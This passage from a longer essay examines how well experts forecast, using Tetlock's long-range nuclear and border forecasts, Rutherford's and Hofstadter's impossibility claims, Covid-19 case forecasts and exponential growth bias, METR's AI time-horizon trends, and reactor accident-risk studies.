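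Hanson was more interested in why so few people check the forecasts they pay for. He had tried to sell companies prediction markets, in which employees forecast outcomes such as sales and completion dates. The companies usually accepted that these forecasts were cheap and more accurate, but still did not want them. He argued that forecasts serve other purposes. Pundits entertain their readers, academics show that they have mastered difficult methods, and a manager who promises too much may get more work out of a team. A hedgehog's clear message and confidence can help with all of these, but Hanson did not think they made her forecasts better. He found it "a bit suspicious" that Cochrane had not offered to help design a fairer test.

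### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also collected a few much longer-range forecasts, which he could not fully score until 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chances that various countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists.

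On nuclear weapons, the specialists won clearly, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. In a follow-up article, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, give each group's average 25-year forecasts, which include these:

| Country | Became a declared nuclear power? | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | yes | 72% | 52% |
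| Pakistan | yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | no | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | no | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | no | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | no | 5% | 10% |

The specialists' lead in discrimination grew with the length of the forecast. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25 years, while the generalists' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists (Brier scores of 0.097 and 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance), and both groups' accuracy fell faster as the forecasts got longer.

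The political scientist Daniel Treisman has suggested a reason for the difference. Building a bomb takes certain technology and a strong motive, and someone who knows the subject can check which countries have both. Borders change for many local reasons, and a specialist on one dispute may know little about the next. His explanation fits the results, but he proposed it after seeing them.

Tetlock and colleagues had expected nuclear specialists to exaggerate the danger, because doing so makes their work look important. Specialists and generalists both overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but the specialists overestimated it less. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

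Tetlock and colleagues admit that the evidence is thin. Only four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 forecasters were nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a chance. The specialists might have done much worse in faster-moving areas of politics or in a less peaceful quarter-century.

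The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war within ten years. Nuclear specialists put it at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better, but this was a single outcome, and a war would have reversed the result.

Long-range forecasting is also difficult because small risks add up faster than people tend to think. If the chance of war is 1% every year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods, though the nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures.

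### Applying the results to AI

Tetlock's study included no technology race like the one to build more capable AI. Nuclear proliferation comes closest, but in 1988 everyone knew that nuclear weapons were possible and what they could do. The uncertainty was about who would build them next. People who forecast AI often have to predict whether anyone can build a certain kind of system at all, and what it would do.

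The finding that experts expect too much change is hard to apply to AI. In predictions about who will govern a country, "more of the same" usually means that the government stays in power. For AI, it could mean that systems stay as capable as they are now or that they keep improving at the recent rate, and these forecasts differ greatly within a few years. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If this holds for AI, forecasts for next year may predict too much change and forecasts for 2050 too little.

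Tetlock's findings about overconfidence probably carry over better, since the finance chiefs and Carlini's readers were also too sure of themselves. But they apply to both sides of the argument about AI. Tetlock has described both "doomster" hedgehogs, who think the world is on the edge of environmental apocalypse, and "boomster" hedgehogs. Someone who derives an AI catastrophe from one big argument is thinking like a hedgehog, and so is someone who is certain for one big reason that AI is a fad. That is a reason to trust both less, particularly if they have excused their past misses, but we can't infer from it which is closer to the truth.

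It is also unclear how much extra weight AI specialists' forecasts deserve. Forecasts of how much computing power companies will have may be more like the nuclear questions, because they depend on a few things that specialists can measure. Forecasts of how governments and workers will react to AI seem more like the questions about borders. AI specialists and superforecasters have since disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction. Tetlock's long-range results don't show who is right, because specialists predicted better than non-specialists on only one of his two subjects.

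## Claims that something could not be done: atomic energy in 1933 and computer chess in 1979

A claim that something can't be done usually has no deadline, so a single success at any later date disproves it. Two well-known examples come from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power in 1933, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1979 dismissed the idea that a machine that could only play chess could beat everyone at it. Both men had relevant expertise. Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus, and Hofstadter had been programming computers since he was a teenager.

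### What Rutherford said

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford described 25 years of work on turning one element into another at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* signed "A. F.", he warned anyone who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine."

*The Times* gave his reasoning, which the physics blog Backreaction quotes in *Advent calendar #23* (2011). A proton fired at an atom might release much more energy than it carried, "but on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way." At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that split lithium atoms with fast protons. Nearly all the protons missed, because a nucleus is tiny and repels them. If each hit released 25 times the energy of one proton, but only one proton in a million hit, the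 experimenter would get back 25 units of energy for every million she put in. To break even, she would need one proton in 25 to hit.

This was a good argument against getting power from proton beams. Accounts differ on how much further Rutherford went. Badash (1986) quotes him as speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* includes the same qualification and adds that other physicists, including Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein, agreed with him. But according to a biography published in 1939, he said that useful control of atomic energy was not likely ever to come, and the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) told newspaper readers in New Zealand, without qualification, that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford's claim was true with the qualification, but physicists in Chicago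 disproved the unqualified version in 1942 when they started the first nuclear chain reaction.

The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford was being guarded. According to Backreaction's summary of his argument, Rutherford knew that neutrons might succeed where protons had failed, and played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible new weapon. Rutherford certainly knew about neutrons, which have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. His talk covered them, and the report in *Nature* predicted that they would become a powerful research tool. It is much harder to establish whether he was hiding his real opinion, but if he was, his remark is not evidence of cognitive bias.

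### Szilard's chain reaction and Fermi's 10%

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about Rutherford's talk in a London newspaper. He later recalled that he was waiting for a traffic light on Southampton Row when he thought of a way to release atomic energy. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, he told one version of the story in which the idea came to him immediately and another in which it took several weeks.

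Szilard wanted to find an element that gives off two neutrons whenever it absorbs one. The reaction would then supply its own neutrons, but it would keep going only if enough of them split another atom. If each neutron led to 1.01 new ones on average, a million neutrons would become about 21 billion after a thousand rounds, while at 0.99 they would dwindle to about 43. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the Chicago experiment, said in a later talk that a slightly higher or lower probability might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible.

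Szilard did not know which element to use. He suspected beryllium because its published mass suggested that it could break apart and release a neutron. But physicists were using the wrong mass for helium, and beryllium turned out to be stable. He then tried indium, which didn't work either. He gave up and, on 21 December 1938, wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent he had applied for on the chain reaction, according to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. A few weeks later, he heard that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium with neutrons.

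Szilard immediately saw that the two fragments of a split uranium nucleus would have more neutrons than they could hold, and should give some off. He wanted physicists to keep this secret from Germany. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and put it at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it." On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in one afternoon.

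Fermi's forecast was much better than a flat denial, and he thought a chain reaction likely enough to set up his own experiment. Szilard had a physical reason for giving higher odds, but it showed only that uranium should emit some neutrons, not that it would emit enough for a chain reaction. The 10% figure for Fermi's forecast also comes from the recollection of Szilard, who turned out to be right.

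Both men later made the opposite mistake. That summer they concluded from their measurements that uranium in ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction. A visiting physicist, George Placzek, then pointed out that the water would absorb too many neutrons. Szilard turned to graphite, which the Chicago reactor used.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of a book about the danger of superhuman AI, retells the exchange between Fermi and Rabi. Rabi's answer applies to other dangers because it is about how seriously to take a 10% risk. His answer would have been just as sensible if Szilard and Zinn had found no neutrons.

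### From "I know no way" to "there is no way"

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken claims that something is impossible into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, a vital fact is still undiscovered, and the forecaster doesn't allow for the chance that it might exist.

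One of Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve is a 1926 paper in which Professor A. W. Bickerton tried to prove that no projectile could reach the moon. Bickerton wrote that lifting one gram out of the earth's gravity takes 15,180 calories and that a gram of nitroglycerine contains less than 1,500, so the explosive could not lift even itself. But the explosive can burn near the ground and give its energy to the payload, without leaving the earth itself. Bickerton's figures therefore show only that a launch needs at least ten grams of explosive for every gram it sends up. According to Clarke, rocket pioneers had already pointed out that other fuels contain much more energy.

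Clarke considered Rutherford's remark a failure of imagination, because Rutherford did not allow for a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. The criticism seems fair if Rutherford made the claim without qualification. Nobody in 1933 could have been expected to know about uranium fission, but Szilard thought of the chain reaction without that knowledge.

The inference at fault runs from "I know no way to do this" to "there is no way to do this". It is sometimes a perfectly good inference. Let p be the probability that a way exists, before anyone asks the expert, and let d be the probability that she would know of a way if there were one. If she knows of none, the probability that one exists is

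p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p is 50%. If she would almost certainly know (d = 95%), her ignorance lowers the probability to about 5%. If she probably wouldn't know (d = 20%), her ignorance lowers it only to about 44%.

An expert's ignorance of how to do something is therefore strong evidence that it won't be done when people have searched thoroughly for a way, or when the question is about next year, since anything that will work by then probably exists in some form already. It is much weaker evidence when the field is young and the deadline is far away or missing. Nuclear physics was a young field in 1933, when the neutron had been known for about a year.

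A law of nature can rule out methods nobody has tried, as conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, including designs nobody has thought of yet. Rutherford's calculation ruled out only one method of releasing atomic energy. Similarly, people who argue that AI will never do something often point to a real weakness of present systems and assume that every system anyone could build would share it.

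### Hofstadter on chess

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) ends one chapter with ten speculations about AI. He asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no, in the sense that a program that did only chess would not be able to. A program with general intelligence might, but it might also say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The psychologist Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that programs would never equal the best players without a general ability to recognise patterns and abstract concepts.

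In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, mainly by looking many moves ahead very quickly. If each side has about 30 legal moves, the next four moves, two by each side, can be played in 30⁴ = 810,000 ways. No person could examine them all during a game, so good players must recognise the few worth considering. A fast enough computer needs much less of this ability.

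The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* when Kasparov was still ahead of Deep Blue. He pointed out that the program could not determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis recalled finding Hofstadter's prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. But he thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Kasparov's later defeat removed that evidence. Davis had already written that such a defeat would not change his mind about the importance of abstraction, which is a reasonable position, but one that no chess result could count against.

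### Judging machines by human standards

Hofstadter's mistake was to expect a machine that plays chess well to be like a person who does. A person who plays well can also hold a conversation, gets bored, and knows what checkmate is, so his reasoning would have been sound for people.

Human-scaled intuition means judging how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could do well on intelligence tests and at board games, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. His explanation, now part of what people call Moravec's paradox, was that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us even though they require enormous computation. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard because we are not very good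 at it.

The paradox is only a rule of thumb, and people tend to illustrate it with striking contrasts. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling day from night, or hard for both, such as forecasting the stock market.

Judging machines by human standards can lead to hype as well as complacency. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually also remember what a client told her last week and notice when she is out of her depth, though the exam hardly tests these abilities. Someone who assumes the same of machines will conclude that a program that passes the exam can do the job. Someone else who sees that program fail at something a child can do may wrongly conclude that it is useless or harmless. The forecasters in a 2022 tournament who expected AI to take much longer than it did to win a mathematics gold medal may have been judging by how few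 people could win one.

Hofstadter's view that beating the world chess champion required general intelligence could have produced both errors. It gave people reason to expect a long wait before 1997, and once Deep Blue won that year, it implied that Deep Blue was generally intelligent.

Anthropomorphism, or attributing human thoughts and feelings to things that may not have them, can also lead people to overestimate or underestimate the danger of a machine. Some people become alarmed when a chatbot sounds resentful, while others feel safe because a program has no ambition. Deep Blue, however, beat Kasparov without having a will to win in any ordinary sense.

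*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that when he learned to program, around 1960, a single typing error could ruin a program. He concluded that computers were rigid, and that it would take hundreds of years to build anything remotely like a human mind. He was generalising from the machines he knew to all machines. Then programs beat the best players at chess and Go, and learned to translate text and write poetry. By 2023 he expected AI to eclipse humanity soon, but he was unsure whether that meant five years, 20 years or some other length of time.

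Hofstadter was right to give up a belief that had failed so often, but his new view may rest partly on the old intuition. In Kim's interview, *Doug Hofstadter*, he reasons that if a system's words consistently correspond to the world, they have meaning, and that where there is meaning there are ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. In people, these occur together. He also mentions that ChatGPT offered a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. A person who wrote as fluently would be very unlikely to make that mistake. None of this shows that his new forecast is wrong, and the five years he mentioned don't end until 2028.

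### How often are denials wrong?

Clarke's often-quoted First Law is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist "states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." His evidence was a list of mistakes he chose after the outcomes were known, which cannot show how often such statements are wrong. If scientists reject 1,000 proposals as impossible and are right about 950, someone collecting their mistakes will still have 50 examples, and few people will remember the correct rejections. Clarke mentions perpetual motion only as an example of a wild idea that scientists rightly reject, but a fair count must include those rejections.

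Some of the famous mistakes are not clearly mistakes. Clarke's list includes Vannevar Bush, who had led American science during the war and told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile nearly twelve years later, in 1957. That is arguably "many" years, although Bush's advice to leave such rockets out of American thinking was bad. The editor of a 2017 reprint of Clarke's chapter adds the astronomer George Airy, who in 1842 called Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer "worthless". But Clarke says in the chapter that nobody at the time could make parts precise enough to build it.

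People retell the Szilard story because he turned out to be right. He was wrong about beryllium, indium and the water reactor before he was right about graphite, and a list of confident claims that something *could* be done would include many from people who never turned out to be right.

A fair test would collect denials as experts make them, record any deadline, and wait. Tetlock's study of political experts did something close to this. Events that his experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time. That is far too often for people who claimed to be certain, but they were still right about 85% of the time, so their denials were not "very probably wrong". Denials about technology may be wrong more often, because many have no deadline and can be disproved at any time, whereas Tetlock's experts were forecasting only a few years ahead.

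## The first months of Covid-19

The World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and a pandemic on 11 March. In the weeks around those dates, researchers began asking experts and the public how many people would catch it and how many would die. Unlike Rutherford's and Hofstadter's claims, these forecasts had deadlines, all within a year.

### What experts and the public expected

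*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 weekly surveys of 41 professional infectious disease modelers. The surveys ran from 18 February to 11 May 2020, with 15 to 22 experts taking part each week. One question asked how many cases the United States would have reported by the end of the week. The experts' combined forecast was 51% too low on average in the first four surveys. In the other nine, the errors averaged 2.5%.

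Individual experts were also too sure of their numbers. In each of the first five surveys, the typical expert scored worse on this question than an imaginary forecaster who gave equal probability to every number between the lowest and highest that any expert had proposed. On 16 and 17 March, 18 experts forecast the number of cases by 29 March. The count reached 139,061, which was more than the largest number that 15 of the 18 had thought possible, as Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) point out in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*

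The experts' combined forecasts did better than their individual ones. McAndrew and Reich averaged the probabilities that the experts gave to each outcome, which produced wide ranges because the experts disagreed. The combined 90% ranges for the end of the week contained the true count all 13 times. McAndrew and Reich suggest that these ranges may have been too wide, but if the weeks were independent, perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would still have about a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of containing the count every time.

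The group recognized early that Covid-19 could kill many Americans. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 had died, it gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The actual total was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000.

Recchia and colleagues ran a survey in Britain, almost all of it between 7 and 12 April. They questioned 140 experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 2,086 members of the public. Each person made four forecasts for the end of 2020 and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The outcomes in this table are estimates, except for the first.

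| | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that contained it | Public's ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

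The experts were overprecise, like the finance chiefs, but the public was much worse. Even the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test gave ranges that contained the truth only 10% to 27% of the time. The public expected far too few infections but thought the virus was several times deadlier than it was.

The experts in this survey may not have been typical, because Recchia and colleagues recruited them on social media. The four questions also concerned a single pandemic, so the survey can't show that experts generally underestimate epidemics. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, experts overestimated deaths. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published Ebola forecasts in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of seven "best case" forecasts were too high. The experts' ranges were too narrow in both outbreaks.

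### A straight line and a doubling curve

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate such growth, often by imagining that the same amount is added each time. Suppose a country has 974 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days. In the first three days it gains 974 cases, or about 325 a day. Someone who assumes it will keep gaining 325 a day will predict the numbers in the middle column.

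| Day | Straight line | Doubling every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 974 | 974 |
| 1 | 1,299 | 1,227 |
| 2 | 1,623 | 1,546 |
| 3 | 1,948 | 1,948 |
| 4 | 2,273 | 2,454 |
| 5 | 2,597 | 3,092 |
| 6 | 2,922 | 3,896 |
| 9 | 3,896 | 7,792 |
| 15 | 5,844 | 31,168 |
| 30 | 10,714 | 997,376 |

On day 4, the straight-line and exponential forecasts are so close that a few late test results could hide the difference. By day 30, the exponential forecast is 93 times the straight-line one. The straight line is slightly too high on days 1 and 2 and too low from day 4 onwards, so the bias might help to explain Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

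Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first well-known experiment on exponential growth bias in 1975. In one task, a figure grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year from 1970, and participants predicted its value in 1979. The correct answer was e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half of the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

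A later paper by Wagenaar and Han Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, gives a formula for the error. When the true series is e^(bx), people answer roughly as if it were e^(βbx), where β is typically below 0.2. With β at 0.2, someone watching a number double every period would expect it to grow by only 15% each period (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). After ten periods, they would expect it to be 4 times as large instead of 1,024 times.

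People make the same mistake with money, because compound interest is exponential. Most participants in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) expected 40 years of savings to grow in a straight line, and so grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement. In 2009, Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman linked the bias to households' actual financial decisions. People with this bias tend to underestimate both what a debt will cost and what savings will earn.

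The size of the error depends on how the question is worded, as Gigerenzer would expect. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave the 974-case example to 459 students in Switzerland in late March 2020. When the students read that cases grew by 26% a day, their median forecast for day 30 was 15,000. When they read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate, it was 256,000. Other students estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases, and their median answer, 30 days, was correct.

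The wording also affected how useful the students thought precautions would be. Slowing the growth to 9% a day would prevent about 986,000 cases in the first 30 days, but students who read about growth rates gave a median estimate of 8,600. When students were asked how much time the precautions would gain before the millionth case, few answered that they would gain almost no time. The median answers were 50 and 60 days, and the correct answer was 50.

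### Correcting the error

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies, run in the second half of March, that tested whether the bias made Americans less willing to accept restrictions. In the first study, participants guessed how many cases the country had had on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the five days by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

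In the second study, some participants first read a short warning that people often forget how the spread speeds up, and that American cases were doubling every three days. They guessed more accurately and supported social distancing more strongly than participants who had not read it. But the warning contained alarming news as well as an explanation of a common mistake, and the news alone might have changed their minds.

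The third study avoids this problem, because everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time. Half then guessed how many cases there would be in 15 days. The other half worked up to that figure in five steps of three days, and their final guesses were 173% higher. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly. This is good evidence that misjudging growth affected opinions, though Lammers and colleagues measured support straight after the exercise and did not check whether anyone stayed at home.

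Exponential growth bias less clearly explains the experts' mistakes, because disease modellers work with exponential curves all the time. They also had very poor data, because the United States was testing few people. The experts surveyed by McAndrew and Reich thought 6% to 16% of American infections had been confirmed, while some later estimates for early March were as low as 0.1%. When testing expanded, reported cases could rise faster than infections, so a modeller who understood exponential growth could still forecast too few cases. The experts' forecasts improved after they began to get weekly feedback, but the spread also slowed that spring, which made it easier to predict.

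### Normalcy bias

Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume, despite a warning, that things will go on as usual. People with this bias put off acting and look for reassurance. The sociologist Thomas Drabek interviewed families who had fled a flood in Denver in 1965. Many had not believed the first warning and had checked it with officials, relatives or neighbours before they left. Checking a warning is sensible when there is time, but the delay is dangerous once the water is rising.

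Officials often worry about the opposite reaction, panic. That can lead them to soften or delay a warning, which gives people who want reassurance another reason to stay where they are. Disaster researchers mostly think this fear is misplaced. A 2025 post on a statistics blog, *The well-meaning but useless or counterproductive social science establishment*, quotes the view that these researchers have largely abandoned the idea of panic because "it neither describes nor explains what people usually do in disaster". It also describes a pundit who warned about panic over the virus in an article of 28 February 2020 and two months later co-wrote a paper saying that researchers should not use the concept.

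Expecting things to go on as usual can be reasonable. Most outbreaks do not become pandemics, and anyone who remembered the Ebola forecasts of 2014 had a reason to doubt alarming ones in January 2020. Suppose that one outbreak in 50 becomes a pandemic. Someone who knows only that there is a new outbreak should use this base rate and put the probability of a pandemic at 2%. Suppose she then learns that the disease is spreading in several countries, which is 20 times more likely if a pandemic is coming than if it is not. Her odds should rise from 1:49 to 20:49, a probability of 29%, and staying at 2% would be normalcy bias.

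Dismissing the danger in January doesn't by itself show that someone was biased. We need to know what evidence they had and whether it changed their mind.

### Projecting AI's progress

AI forecasters face a similar choice between a straight line and a curve. METR, a research non-profit, measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, and the tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a time horizon of one hour does not mean that the system can work alone for an hour.

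METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The time horizon grew by 260 minutes in nine months, or about 29 minutes a month. If it kept growing by that amount each month, it would reach 407 minutes, or 6.8 hours, in February 2026. But it had also multiplied by 5.3 over the nine months, or by about 1.75 every three months. If it kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 559 minutes, or 9.3 hours, by the same date.

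METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours. Both projections were too low, but the straight line was further off and would not have reached 12 hours until January 2027.

METR initially estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that fixing a statistical mistake lowered recent systems' time horizons by up to 20%. The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 predates the fix. If the fix lowered that estimate by the full 20% and left the older system's unchanged, the projections for February 2026 would fall to 5.4 hours for the straight line and 6.9 hours for the curve, making both less accurate.

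The measurements are very uncertain, however. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a difference of two or three hours between projections means little. A comparison over a longer period is more informative. In the January table, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. A straight line from there through Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches only 82 minutes in November 2025, well below METR's interval for Opus 4.5, while an exponential curve through the same two systems reaches about 180 minutes, just inside it.

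METR's evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. Of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human completion times, and the rest have estimates. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

Equal proportional increases in AI's time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially.

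### When exponential growth ends

No physical process can grow exponentially forever. If the 974 cases kept doubling every three days, there would be more cases than people on Earth by day 69. An epidemic slows before then because the virus runs out of people to infect, or because people change their behaviour. The usual result is an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off.

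Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, accept that S-curves may be more appropriate for long-run questions. Some psychologists think people underestimate exponential growth because most growth they meet in daily life slows down. That is a fair defence of the habit, but not of the students' answers about the 974 cases, because the students were told that the doubling continued for 30 days.

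It is hard to predict when the bend will come. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the bend in June 2025. This kind of S-curve levels off at twice its height at the bend. In METR's January figures, the best systems of mid-2025 had time horizons of roughly two to three and a half hours, which would put the ceiling at about four to seven hours. Opus 4.6's measured time horizon of 12 hours is well above that.

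The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) mentions a preprint that made the same argument, and says new models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it the day it came out. It calls the tendency to underestimate AI "exponential blindness". But a forecaster who predicts a slowdown too early may still be right that one will come, and it helps if she can say what will cause it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up so much of companies' computing budgets that they can no longer expand it as fast.

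It is easy to extrapolate too far because small differences in the growth rate also compound. METR's January report gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days since 2019. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in late 2027 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one. Both dates assume that the growth rate holds for more than seven further doublings, on tasks far longer than any METR can reliably measure. If growth slows, forecasters will have overestimated the technology whether they expected such a system to cure diseases (hype) or to wipe people out (doom).

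## Official accident odds for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

Engineers who estimate the odds of a rare accident may wait decades for an outcome, whereas experts forecasting Covid-19 could check their predictions against a new case count every week. In the early 1970s, no commercial reactor of the usual American type had melted down, so nobody could estimate the risk by counting past meltdowns. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, asked a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen to calculate it instead. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the safety official Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

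The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

### Adding up the parts

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and traces what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a loss of cooling, and works back to its possible causes. Engineers may never have seen a meltdown, but they have seen many pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine those probabilities to get the odds of a meltdown.

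Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. But if one pump failure in ten comes from something that stops both pumps, such as a fire in the room they share, the chance is about 1 in 900. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and they make the backup pump much less protective than it seemed.

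A fault tree also gives a probability of zero to anything its makers leave out. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed three of the main branches, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but people put it at only 14%. Car mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing. (A premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why, is one way to look for missing branches.)

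### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the old regulator, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) thought the method was sound but found serious problems with how Rasmussen's team had used it.

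One calculation estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods used to shut down a reactor would all fail. Each rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods failed independently, the chance of all three failing was 1 in a trillion. If 1% of single failures also made the other two rods fail, it was 1 in a million. The team didn't know which model was right, so it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. The ordinary average would have been 1 in 2 million, or 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", though they did not think the calculation affected the overall result more than many others did.

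They also doubted that fires contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Rasmussen's team analysed the fire in an appendix. They treated the failure of the last four pressure-relief valves, after five and a half hours, as a random event that had a 63% chance of happening sooner, but the valves had failed because they ran out of compressed air. By the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

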